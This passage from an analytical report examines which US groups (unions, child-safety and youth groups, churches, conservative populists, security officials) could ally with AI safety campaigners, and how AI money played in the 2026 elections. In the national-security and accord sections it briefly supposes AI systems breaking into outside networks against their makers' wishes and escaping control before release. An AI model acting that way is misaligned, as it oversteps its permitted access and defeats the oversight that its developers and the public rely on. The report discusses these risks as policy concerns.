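The building trades also limit what the AFL-CIO can do. Chrissy Lynch, who leads the Massachusetts federation and helps run the AFL-CIO's task force on AI, opposes the national moratorium that Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want. Mills Rodrigo reports that Weingarten's union does not support it either, though she appeared at an event where Sanders presented the legislation. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) reports that some of the federation's members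 see data centres as a source of jobs, while others think the AI run in them will take their jobs.

Some union members have publicly opposed data centres. Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, argued in September that labour should unite against them because of the technology they make possible. A delegate to the convention of AFSCME, the union of state and local government workers, submitted *Data Centers*, a resolution asking the union and its affiliates to consider supporting state and local moratoriums. Another AFSCME resolution, *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2026), says officials use AI as an excuse to cut services, eliminate jobs and outsource work. Office staff and public employees have more to lose from AI than plumbers do, and very little to gain from a new data centre.

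AI safety groups might avoid a fight with the building trades by asking for rules on what companies do inside data centres rather than opposing their construction. A law requiring safety tests before a model's release would not change a pipefitter's wage. A long halt to frontier development would conflict more with the trades' interests, because it would reduce demand for new sites. NABTU could probably stay neutral on testing, but it would have good reason to oppose PauseAI.

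### Child-safety and youth groups

Child-safety and youth groups have fewer members than unions but overlap much more with AI safety groups. On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations told Senate leaders that advanced AI presents "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity", in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signers included Common Sense Media, which reviews films, games and apps for parents; Design It For Us, a youth coalition that campaigns for safer social media; Encode, a youth-led group that works on AI; and the Institute for Family Studies.

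The signers' requests were all about AI development or who may regulate it. They asked for mandatory government safety standards, independent audits of advanced models, and a federal law that leaves states free to add stricter rules. They mentioned protections for children who use chatbots only near the end, among other measures that deserve attention. An AI safety group could have written the same letter, and several such groups signed it, but no labour union did.

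Encode's agenda has overlapped with the movement's for longer. It co-sponsored SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. A law like that could reduce extinction risk if the auditors knew what to look for and the state could act on what they found. Encode's supporters are also in the age group most worried about extinction in YouGov's older polling, so it has less persuading to do than a union would.

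Parents' groups usually prioritize laws narrower than those aimed at extinction risk. Common Sense Media sponsored AB 1064, a California bill to keep companion chatbots away from minors if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or posing certain other dangers. Governor Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. The bill would have protected some teenagers but done little to reduce extinction risk.

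In return, these groups would want AI safety groups to support chatbot rules for children, a modest request since few people in the movement oppose such rules. The danger is that politicians could offer them those rules on their own. In December 2025, Trump ordered his advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt many state AI laws but not those on child safety. Such a deal would give parents' groups most of what they want while removing state rules on frontier models. Common Sense Media and the other signatories of the September letter committed themselves to asking for more than that, but they are not obliged to reject a good offer.

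The family groups' weak point is their size. A parent who checks Common Sense Media's film reviews has not joined the organization and won't necessarily answer a call to lobby Congress. These groups can give a bill credibility and supply witnesses for a hearing, but local parents' associations, with their meetings and email lists, might be better at getting people to a rally. Seismic's message test suggests that the family groups' subject would appeal to people without children as well as to parents.

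### Actors, writers and other creative workers

Actors and writers have already struck over AI. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, for 118. The writers won a rule that studios may not treat AI output as a writer's work. The actors won the right to be asked for consent and paid when a studio makes a digital replica of them. SAG-AFTRA is small for a national union, with about 160,000 members, but some are famous enough to get a subject onto the evening news.

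More than 5 million people work in film, television, music and other creative jobs, according to the AFL-CIO's June resolution, though many belong to no union. On their behalf, the federation wants companies to get consent and pay for copyrighted work before training AI on it. It also wants Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act, which would give people control over digital copies of their voice and likeness.

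The NO FAKES Act would not reduce extinction risk, since a dangerous system doesn't need to imitate anyone's voice. A strict rule on training data could slow development a little by making it more expensive. But the richest companies could afford the licences, and might welcome a cost that their smaller competitors can't pay.

Payment could also end the alliance. A novelist who objects to a company copying her books without permission may be content once it pays her every year, and she then earns more if the company does well. Creative workers would be more dependable partners on demands that money can't settle, such as public disclosure of what a company trained its model on and what the model can do.

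### Local campaigns against data centres

Local campaigns against data centres are the most visible opposition to AI in the United States. Most Americans don't want a data centre built near them, and voters backed several measures against data centres in November. The campaigns have no national membership list, so nobody knows how many people take part, but they regularly fill town halls. At some of the meetings Levy describes, only union representatives spoke in favour of the proposed data centre.

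Opponents of data centres object to higher bills for electricity and water, shortages of both, noise, and changes to the place where they live. *Labor Must Lead Fight Against AI Bosses* (2026), an article in Workers Vanguard, the newspaper of a small Trotskyist party, adds tax breaks and the non-disclosure agreements that keep residents from learning about a deal until late. The newspaper has its own reasons to stress corporate secrecy. The article also suggests that people who dislike AI in general fight data centres because they have few other ways to act against it. If so, some of them might be interested in a wider campaign.

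These campaigns attract people whom AI safety groups rarely meet. In *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms* (In These Times), two organisers from Make the Road Action describe canvassing working-class Latino voters in Reading and Hazleton, two Pennsylvania towns where Trump had been strong. More than 77 percent of the voters they surveyed in the area were worried about the growth of data centres, especially because of electricity bills. The survey is the advocacy group's own, so the exact figure should be treated with caution, but higher bills are a believable reason for a Trump voter and a left-wing canvasser to agree.

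It is much less clear whether these campaigns slow frontier AI. When a town refuses permission, the company loses the time and money it spent on that site. Its next model is delayed only if it can't find another site with enough power or rent computers elsewhere in time. A large company usually has several sites in preparation, so one refusal probably affects the data centre's location more than the model's release date. Many data centres also have little to do with frontier AI, since they run services like video streaming and online banking.

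Mark McManus, president of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, told Levy that "the data centers would still be getting built" if his union refused to work on them. He was talking about a boycott by workers, not a ban by a town or state. Non-union builders could take over some of the work, since only about a third of commercial construction uses union labour. But McManus also said that his members work on more than 90 percent of data centre projects, so replacing them would take time. National unions would also have less reason to fight moratoriums if these didn't affect how much was built.

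If many places refused data centers at once, companies could run short of sites with enough power. A national moratorium would have a larger effect, though companies would look for sites abroad and could keep improving their models on the computers they already have. For someone worried about extinction, a limit on the computing power used to train a single model would be more precise. It would apply wherever the data center was, and it would not restrict the computing that hospitals and banks rely on.

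Local campaigners would also settle for much less. Rob Bair, who leads Pennsylvania's building trades council, advises towns to ask technology companies for what they need, such as changes to the plans or millions of dollars for schools. A resident worried about noise may be satisfied with a thicker wall. AI safety groups could help her get documents released or find an engineer to check the company's figures, and she might then listen to their other concerns. But they would quickly lose her trust if she found out they didn't care about her water bill.

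### Shared demands and points of conflict

Encode and the AFT's president are closest to AI safety groups on policy, while the AFL-CIO and the data centre campaigns can reach far more people. The table lists what AI safety groups could ask for alongside each ally and where they would probably disagree. The membership figures overlap because the AFL-CIO's total includes the AFT, the nurses, the actors and most of the building trades.

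| Possible ally | Size | Shared demand | Effect of the ally's own priorities on extinction risk | Point of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFL-CIO | Nearly 15 million | Testing and transparency | Small | Building trades' jobs; union rights as a condition of endorsement |
| AFT | 1.875 million | A pause on dangerous frontier AI; a ban on recursive self-improvement | Large for the pause, if enforced; small for the school rules | Agreements with AI companies; members' pensions |
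| Teamsters | About 1.3 million | Human control of vehicles | Almost none | Compensation could replace limits on AI |
| National Nurses United | About 225,000 | Human authority over machines | Small | Focus on hospitals |
| Building trades | Over 3 million, including Canada | Perhaps safety tests for models | None, or harmful if they speed up construction | Any halt that reduces building work |
| Child-safety groups | Large audiences, few active members | Binding standards and outside audits | Almost none for chatbot age limits | A separate deal on children in exchange for preemption |
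| Encode and other youth groups | Small | Binding standards and outside audits | Potentially large | Few, apart from limited numbers |
| Actors and writers | About 160,000 in SAG-AFTRA | Disclosure of training data | Almost none | Licence fees could end their opposition |
| Data centre campaigns | Unknown, but widespread | Public information and local consent | Small for one site, larger for many | Local concessions; hostility from building trades |

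## Which churches, conservatives and security groups could be enlisted?

Churches, conservative populists and national security officials could bring people into an AI movement whom unions and youth groups rarely reach. Many of them have already warned about AI, but usually about its effects on work, families or the country's defences. Far fewer have warned that it could cause human extinction.

### The Catholic Church

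About one in five American adults is Catholic, and Pope Leo XIV has spoken about AI often. He named it as one of humanity's biggest challenges within days of his election in 2025, then made it the subject of his first encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching), *Magnifica Humanitas*. He launched it at the Vatican in May 2026 with Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah. According to *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (US Conference of Catholic Bishops, 2026), church leaders had by then been talking to Silicon Valley executives for nearly a decade, in meetings called the Minerva Dialogues.

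Pope Leo talks mostly about dignity, work and power. In August he told Catholic legislators that algorithms were creating a new form of domination and that AI threatened the family (Gioino, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*). A Catholic could agree with all of that and still dismiss the idea that AI could cause human extinction.

Pope Leo speaks more cautiously about catastrophe, but he does not dismiss it. Reporters on his flight home from France in late September asked him what the United States and China should do to prevent catastrophic risks from AI. Trump had called fears of AI going rogue a "hoax". Winfield reports in *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not ‘fake news’* that Leo said the fears were not "fake news" and that people should take the experts' concerns seriously. Leo added that he was not in panic mode and that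 he sleeps at night.

The pope is closer to AI safety groups in his demands than in his tone. Winfield notes that the encyclical calls for robust regulation and slower development. A movement could therefore cite the pope when asking Catholics to support a slowdown, without first convincing them that extinction is likely.

The Vatican had also mentioned existential risk before Leo's election. *Antiqua et Nova*, issued by two of its departments in January 2025, notes that some AI researchers consider autonomous weapons an existential risk because they could threaten the survival of whole regions or of humanity. It calls for serious attention to this danger. But the passage is about war, so it doesn't cover a superintelligent system escaping from a company's laboratory.

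So far the Church has mainly addressed people who have power. In October Pope Leo told a Vatican gathering of AI researchers that the "most urgent" challenge was to find international institutions that would put ethical principles into practice, according to Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race* (2026). There is little sign of a similar effort on AI in American parishes, although the bishops have a precedent for one. Their *Pastoral Plan for Pro-Life Activities* (1975) asked Catholics to form anti-abortion groups in every congressional district.

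Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment shows how little of a pope's message may reach parishioners. Danielsen, DiLeo and Burke (2021), in *U.S. Catholic bishops' silence and denialism on climate change*, checked about 12,000 columns that American bishops wrote for their diocesan newspapers between 2014 and 2019. Fewer than 1 percent mentioned climate change.

Not all Catholics who did hear the message welcomed it. *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?* (Li, Hilgard and colleagues, 2016) found that conservatives who knew of the encyclical were less worried about climate change than conservatives who did not. Conservative Catholics who knew of it also saw the pope as less credible on the subject. This is a correlation, and conservatives who follow such news may already have been more sceptical. Leo has openly contradicted a president whom most Catholic voters supported in 2024,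 so he could face the same reaction on AI.

### Evangelicals and other religious bodies

The Southern Baptist Convention is the largest Protestant denomination in the country, with more than 12 million members. In June 2023 its delegates passed a resolution, *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*, which asked government and industry leaders to develop and regulate these tools with great care and to centre any rules on human dignity. The delegates did not discuss extinction. Southern Baptist churches also govern themselves, so no resolution can oblige a pastor to preach about AI or host a meeting.

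Some evangelicals have a religious reason not to fear extinction. In 2019 the Southern Baptist Convention's public policy arm published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*, which dozens of evangelical leaders signed. The signers expected AI to surpass many human abilities, but said "we do not fear what is to come" because nothing people create can thwart God's plan. Telling them that AI will probably kill everyone contradicts their theology as well as their view of technology. A campaigner might do better to talk about people's duty to look after what God has made, which doesn't require predicting how the world ends.

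Two evangelicals with access to Trump have come closer to the AI safety position. In May 2025 Johnnie Moore, who had advised Trump, and Samuel Rodriguez, who leads a large network of Hispanic evangelical churches, wrote him an open letter. They supported AI tools that cure diseases and solve practical problems, but objected to developing autonomous machines that are smarter than humans and that nobody knows how to control. They were writing as two leaders, and their congregations had not voted on the letter.

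Jewish and Muslim leaders have mostly spoken about AI ethics in general. In January 2023 Israeli rabbis and a Muslim forum from Abu Dhabi signed the *Rome Call for AI Ethics*, a Vatican document with principles such as transparency, inclusion and reliability, but neither group speaks for American congregations. In the United States, the law committee of Conservative Judaism approved an opinion by Rabbi Daniel Nevins in 2019, *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, which considers who is responsible when a machine acts on its own. That question could interest rabbis in the control of more powerful systems, though approving a legal opinion takes much less commitment than campaigning.

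The large Black denominations seem to have said little nationally about catastrophic risk from AI. Black residents of Memphis have fought xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over the gas turbines at its data centre, and in 2025 the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, threatened to sue over the pollution. Like other data centre campaigners, they object to the site rather than to the AI models.

None of these bodies appears to have started organising its congregations on extinction risk, so religious groups are weaker allies at present than you would expect from their membership. But a church that decided to act would already have a weekly audience and a building to meet in.

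### Populists and family-policy groups

Conservative populists are further along, because some have asked for specific controls on the most advanced models. In May 2026 Humans First organised a letter in which Steve Bannon and more than 60 others aligned with Trump asked the White House for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous systems before companies deploy them, according to Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026). The signers compared such systems to nuclear materials and aircraft. They also objected to "unelected elites" experimenting on the public, a complaint that has little to do with extinction but leads them to the same demand.

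The letter's main gap is that it covers only deployment. A company could train a very dangerous model and use it internally for months without asking for approval, because it had not released the model. People who fear a loss of control also worry about that period, since a system could escape before release.

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri put similar ideas into the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. The bill would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying their systems, or pay at least $1 million a day. Testers would look for signs that a system could escape human control, among other dangers. Few bills from either party match the concerns of AI safety groups so closely. But Hawley also talks a great deal about jobs and children, and he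 could get results on those subjects without the testing bill.

Conservative family and women's groups don't all agree about AI, so a campaigner can't assume that any one of them wants it to slow down. The Institute for Family Studies signed the September 2026 letter that warned senators of existential risk, while other conservative organisations have backed the administration. Independent Women (2026), a conservative women's group, published a coalition letter in March that praised Trump's proposed federal framework for AI and asked Congress to remove the remaining barriers to American leadership.

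The same disagreement exists in Congress. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, has proposed a federal AI law called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. According to her office's *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*, it would make data centre operators pay the full cost of their energy and water infrastructure and turn Trump's order against "woke AI" in government into law. The free-market conservatives at the Taxpayers Protection Alliance nonetheless urged Congress to reject her draft in *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance*, calling it a "radical regulatory regime" that would hand China the lead.

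### Geoffrey Miller's case for recruiting the right

Geoffrey Miller, a conservative psychology professor, thinks AI safety groups have neglected allies like these. He writes that most people in AI safety advocacy lean left, although Republicans controlled the White House and both houses of Congress at the time. He made this argument in September 2025 at the National Conservatism conference in Washington, an annual meeting of the nationalist right. About 1,200 people attended, including administration staff. He posted the text on LessWrong as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025).

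Miller began by telling the audience that he puts the chance of human extinction well above 50 percent if companies build superintelligence. He said that many people seem "weirdly unconcerned" by extinction, so he spent most of the talk on what would happen if humanity survived.

In that future, he argued, AI tutors would give companies ideological control over the next generation. Machines would take every job, leaving families dependent on welfare paid for by the same companies. Young people would prefer artificial partners to human ones. Superintelligence would become a false god for developers who had no other religion. With each point, he presented superintelligence as a threat to something his audience already cared about. On work, for example, he compared AI systems to immigrants who would never assimilate.

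Beyond regulation, he called for a global shutdown of superintelligence development and a campaign to "stigmatize and ostracize" anyone trying to build it. The campaign would treat developers as traitors to the nation and apostates to the faith.

Miller considered the talk fairly successful, judging by the questions and the conservative media interest that followed, including an interview with Bannon's *War Room* programme. He did not measure whether it changed anyone's mind. The other talks he lists suggest that the audience was still far from sharing his main concern. Hawley spoke about AI and unemployment, and other speakers covered censorship and transhumanism (using technology to move beyond human limits).

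Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong member, had expected to support the post but couldn't, because he thought the talk demonised everyone associated with building AI and much of the AI safety community. Miller had named rationalists, the community LessWrong grew out of, among those who put their faith in superintelligence instead of traditional religion. Sotala feared that conservatives persuaded by the talk would dismiss the people who had done the most work on the problem.

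Miller answered that stigma was the main social power the movement had, and that regulation and treaties would not be enough without it. He also said technical safety work often helps companies look responsible while they continue the race. This doesn't really answer Sotala's objection, because a law on dangerous AI needs engineers who can tell whether a model is dangerous, and many of them work for AI companies or belong to the community Miller attacked. Miller's approach also conflicts with that of the pope, who launched his encyclical beside a co-founder of one of those companies.

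Another reason to doubt such an alliance is that many conservative complaints about AI concern its politics or its effect on families, and a company could answer some of them by changing how its chatbot talks. A chatbot that defended marriage and Christianity could still run on the same dangerous system. Nationalists may also dislike the international agreements that a global halt would need. But allies don't have to agree on everything. A conservative who wants to stop superintelligence because he believes it offends God can still join others in asking Congress to act.

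### National security

There are too few national security professionals to turn out large crowds, but politicians in both parties listen to them. They may find it easier than most voters do to take the risk of losing control of AI seriously, because parts of it resemble problems they already know. An AI agent that breaks into other systems against its makers' wishes is a little like a spy inside a government department, since it has access to valuable things and nobody can be sure what it will do with that access. Armies also have little use for weapons they might not be able to control.

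In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) tried to describe the danger in terms that defence officials use. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang came from the technology industry. They argued that if one country seemed close to dominating the world with superintelligence, its rivals would have reason to sabotage the project. They compared this threat of sabotage to nuclear deterrence. They also recommended keeping advanced chips away from terrorists and hostile states. A security official could accept most of this without believing that AI is likely to kill everyone.

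Security groups' concerns overlap most with the movement's on cyberattacks, biological weapons and the theft of AI models. The overlap is weaker on the alignment problem, because an official who worries mainly about terrorists might be satisfied if companies checked their customers' identities.

Competition with China gives security hawks a reason to oppose slowing AI development. *Trump sees the China threat* (Babin, 2026), by a Republican congressman from Texas, presents AI as a race with China that depends on smart policy, "not government control". A paper from the Senate Commerce Committee makes the same argument and adds that Americans rejected European-style rules when they elected Trump. For people who think this way, a year's delay could let the Chinese military get ahead.

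Miller's answer was that the two countries are racing off a cliff, so each would stop once it saw the drop. A simple calculation shows what that depends on. Suppose China has agreed to stop, and Washington is deciding whether to build superintelligence alone. Score the benefit of winning as 1, the loss from a catastrophe as 9 and a halt by both sides as 0. If *p* is the chance that building it ends in catastrophe, then building is worth:

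(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 9 = 1 − 10*p*

With Miller's estimate of over 50 percent, the result is below −4, so Washington would keep its promise even if it could cheat without getting caught. A hawk who puts the chance at 1 percent gets +0.9 and would want to cheat. The break-even point is 10 percent, but these scores are invented, and a loss of 99 instead of 9 would lower it to 1 percent. Miller's claim that nobody would be tempted to break a ban therefore holds only if both governments think the danger is large compared with the prize.

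The calculation also depends on China actually stopping. If China builds superintelligence anyway, an American halt would leave most of the risk in place and give China any benefits. Security hawks are therefore unlikely to support a halt without a reliable way to verify that China has stopped, such as monitoring large computing sites.

Limits on chip exports are easier for both sides to support. Hawks want them because they keep China behind, and people worried about extinction may want them because a larger American lead leaves more time for safety work. In 2025 Jim Banks, a Republican senator who spoke at the National Conservatism conference, sponsored a bill with Elizabeth Warren to give American buyers priority over Chinese ones for advanced chips. The risk for AI safety groups is that the government might use the extra time to speed up AI development instead.

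Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). A few days later, Trump asked "Why would I want to do anything?" and made clear that he did not want much more cooperation than that.

### Obstacles in the Republican Party

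Trump is the largest obstacle. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the removal of Biden's AI policies as the start of "a new era of innovation". Some of his officials still drafted an order in spring 2026 requiring 90 days of government testing before the release of an advanced model. Trump cancelled the signing in May. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and he didn't want to get in the way of that, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*.

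David Sacks seems to have helped change the outcome. CGTN (2026) reports that White House staff were blindsided because they had believed Sacks supported the order, though CGTN is a Chinese state broadcaster with its own reasons to report disorder in Washington. The Next Web reported that the version Trump signed privately in June asks companies to submit models for review 30 days before release, but they may decline. The order also has the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency work with companies to find and fix software flaws.

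Trump's attacks on people worried about AI then made it harder for other Republicans to express concern. The left-leaning New Republic argued this in September in *Trump’s Angry New Tirades on AI Wreck GOP Midterm Strategy* (2026). Some conservative writers sided with Trump. In *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough*, Doescher (2026) complained that Democrats had marched "in lockstep" behind the heads of AI laboratories who wanted regulation and a slowdown. Once a slowdown looks like a Democratic cause, Republicans who support one risk a primary challenge, even though many Republican voters want more regulation.

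Technology donors give Republicans another reason to hold back. Musk spent more than $250 million helping Trump and other Republicans in 2024, and a founder who gives that much can get meetings that a pastor worried about AI can't. At a White House lunch in September 2026, Trump sat between Musk and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips for advanced AI. These donors disagree about policy, and Musk himself has warned that AI could cause human extinction, but few of them want outsiders to control their companies.

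Many Republicans also distrust the donors behind AI safety. Dustin Moskovitz, who funded much of the field through Open Philanthropy, has given tens of millions of dollars to Democratic causes. Sacks thinks effective altruists exaggerate the danger, while Miller thinks they are naive about AI companies. The two disagree about nearly everything else in AI policy, so an AI safety group can't win over both by changing its message.

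In July, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and other conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). The money could pay for conservative staff and messengers. But Anthropic is a major funder of Public First Action, so opponents can say that a Silicon Valley company is paying for the campaign, which may persuade populists who despise such companies.

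### Sean Spicer's proposal and the White House accord

Two days after the midterm elections, Sean Spicer, Trump's first press secretary, urged his party to take up AI safety in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (Spicer, 2026). He argued that Republicans had lost ground on the issue but could win it by 2028 if they turned Trump's accord with the AI companies into law. Because his argument is about winning elections, it may persuade Republicans more than a warning about extinction would. It also lets them support regulation while giving Trump the credit.

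Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it sets out four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it is aligned, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should make sure that models do not hack other systems in unintended ways.
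2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

For example, if a model in training broke into an outside network, the first team should notice, the second should check the response, the auditor should judge whether the controls had failed, and the board committee should insist on a repair. No government official is involved in these steps. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it, along with a committee of about ten people. Rugaber and colleagues point out that some of the companies were already doing part of what the accord calls for.

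For people worried about extinction, the accord improves on the Humans First letter in one way, by covering training as well as deployment. Its weakness is that the company remains the final judge of its own safety. The table compares it with the other Republican proposals.

| Proposal | Who would check the model | When | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans First letter | Government | Before deployment | Yes |
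| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Department of Energy | Before deployment | Yes |
| Draft order that Trump dropped | Government, for 90 days | Before release | Yes |
| Order of June 2026 | Government, for 30 days | Before release | No |
| White House accord | Company staff, an outside auditor and a board committee | Training and deployment | No |
| Accord made law, as Spicer proposes | The same, unless Congress added a regulator | Training and deployment | Yes |

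Congress would have to settle several things that the accord leaves open. The accord doesn't set a level of danger at which a company must stop training, and a law without one could require an audit but let the company keep training after a bad result. Congress would also have to decide who chooses the auditor, since an auditor who depends on a company for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.

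The accord's signatories, Trump included, agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. That gives Republicans a way to propose regulation without opposing the president, although on the day he signed he also promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology. If they did, AI safety groups would have to decide whether to support a weak law in the hope of strengthening it later. That decision would be harder if Republicans also used the law to preempt state rules on advanced models, because the states would lose those rules in exchange for audits that the companies had already promised.

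## What did the 2026 elections show about AI as a voting issue?

Voters in 2026 could reject data centres in local ballot measures, and they could reject candidates backed by AI money. They had hardly any chance to vote on existential risk because few candidates campaigned on it. The results are therefore better evidence of how Americans feel about the AI industry than of how many would join a movement to prevent extinction.

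### The New York primary

The most expensive fight was June's Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, while Public First, the network of super PACs linked to Public First Action, spent about $15 million supporting him (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

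Other totals differ a little. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two networks had spent $21.3 million on Bores's race, 42 percent of their primary spending. Fortune (2026) put the total at $27 million, which may include allied committees such as Dream NYC, whose donors include staff at Anthropic and OpenAI.

Leading the Future's attacks may explain Bores's defeat, although Public First spent nearly twice as much on the other side. Leading the Future did not celebrate the result. When Axios asked about it for *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), the group's co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that it would keep backing candidates who want a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails".

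Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin's group campaigns for AI safety laws, so he has a reason to prefer this account. Little-known candidates also tend to gain support as voters learn their names, and Bores had $15 million in supportive spending to help with that, so nobody can tell how much of his rise came from the backlash.

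Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser about to join OpenAI, also suspected that the plan had backfired. In a post quoted by Encode AI, he wrote that it wasn't crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have supported Bores. Lasher, unlike Bores, wants a moratorium on data centres, so the industry may have helped elect the candidate who could harm it more.

Lasher may also have won for reasons unrelated to the money. Leicht writes in *The Flood* that he was the presumptive nominee from the start. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so a Democrat who feared AI could vote for him without giving up on the issue. On victory night he told the two AI companies he blamed for the spending, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Some voters may have seen Bores as one AI company's candidate, though only a survey of those voters could show it.

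AI safety groups lost a well-informed ally in Congress, but the seat went to someone who also wants rules on AI, so the primary is poor evidence that voters reject AI safety. It does show that $15 million can't guarantee a win even in a primary, where advertising is usually most effective.

### Who paid, and how much

Four networks did most of the AI-related spending that mattered in November. The table combines donor information and results from Gage, whose guide also covers the networks' smaller allies.

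| Network | Who paid | Approach in the general election | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Supported both parties, mostly in safe seats | Lost in South Carolina, Montana's 1st district and North Carolina's 1st; won Florida's 25th and safe seats |
| Public First | Dario Amodei and other Anthropic staff; Anthropic funds the linked nonprofit | Supported both parties | Four Democrats won; one of five Republicans won |
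| Guardrails Alliance | AI industry employees, the AFT and a union of university professors | Opposed five candidates | All five lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Apparently Democratic donors; a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign helps lead it | Opposed six candidates | All six lost |

By 6 November, AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on advertising and other direct efforts to elect or defeat candidates. The industry side spent $27.9 million, while Public First, the two populist committees and their allies spent a combined $44.4 million, which Gage does not break down by group. Stan cites a separate count of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

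The lower total is probably incomplete. It includes $3.2 million that Leading the Future spent in South Carolina's Senate race, but press reports put that spending at $4.8 million. It also predates the committees' post-election reports, due on 3 December. Super PACs must disclose late advertising within 24 hours, so the December reports are more likely to reveal new donors than much new spending.

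Leading the Future spent far less on candidates than its fundraising had suggested. In April it said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). By July its three main super PACs had raised $75.8 million and spent $24.7 million on races, according to writer Molly White's site, Citation Needed. About $8 million of the spending opposed Democrats, roughly the amount spent against Bores, and none opposed Republicans. Some of the remaining money may have gone to its affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors.

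Both networks became more cautious after the primaries. Just before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. A campaign finance researcher told him that the companies had underestimated how much the public hated data centres. Leading the Future, which ended the campaign with just over $20 million, says instead that it held back because it is planning for 2028.

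### What the advertisements said

Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) is the most detailed record of the year's advertising, and covers Democratic campaigns and their allies as well as the four AI networks. It found messages about holding technology companies to account in 136 federal and governors' races, with estimated spending of $60 million. Tech Oversight had found only two such ads from 2020 to 2024. The group campaigns against the big technology companies and published its count to argue that the message was working.

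Most of the ads linked technology companies and data centres to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. An Arizona ad tied Republican Eli Crane to Jeff Bezos and handouts for data centres. A North Carolina ad attacked Laurie Buckhout for having the support of Leading the Future, an AI super PAC. Some candidates warned about AI's dangers, but this was not among the most common themes.

The best-known example was in South Carolina, where Democrat Annie Andrews beat Senator Darline Graham, whom she called "Data Center Darline". According to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), Andrews portrayed Graham as more interested in promoting the president's data centre than in lowering people's bills.

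AI safety groups also advertise on other subjects. Leicht describes a campaign by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which is connected to Public First, against a Democratic congresswoman who had helped draft a federal AI bill. The ads attacked the bill for preempting state laws, and one used images of a candlelight vigil for dead children. They did not discuss whether the bill would make advanced AI safer, the question most relevant to extinction.

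Tech Oversight argues that 130 campaigns would not have paid for these ads unless careful testing had shown that they worked. But campaigns also copy one another and hire the same consultants. *It was a data center election after all* (2026), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, cites an analysis in which Democrats who led their advertising with data centres tended to do worse than those who didn't. The article suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, so Democrats could distinguish themselves less on the issue. Candidates in difficult districts may also have used the issue more. Either could explain the pattern even if the ads themselves didn't lose votes.

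### Party explains most of the results

Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) projected a Democratic gain of seven Senate seats, enough to control the chamber, and found that independents had voted for Democratic House candidates by 56 to 39 percent. Any committee that mostly supported Democrats or opposed Republicans would therefore have looked effective.

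Comparing the candidates Gage names can roughly separate the effect of party from the effect of AI money. The next table counts those candidates backed by Public First, Leading the Future or the Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group that favours AI development. It leaves out Leading the Future's safe-seat wins.

| Source of support | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety money | 4 won, 0 lost | 1 won, 4 lost |
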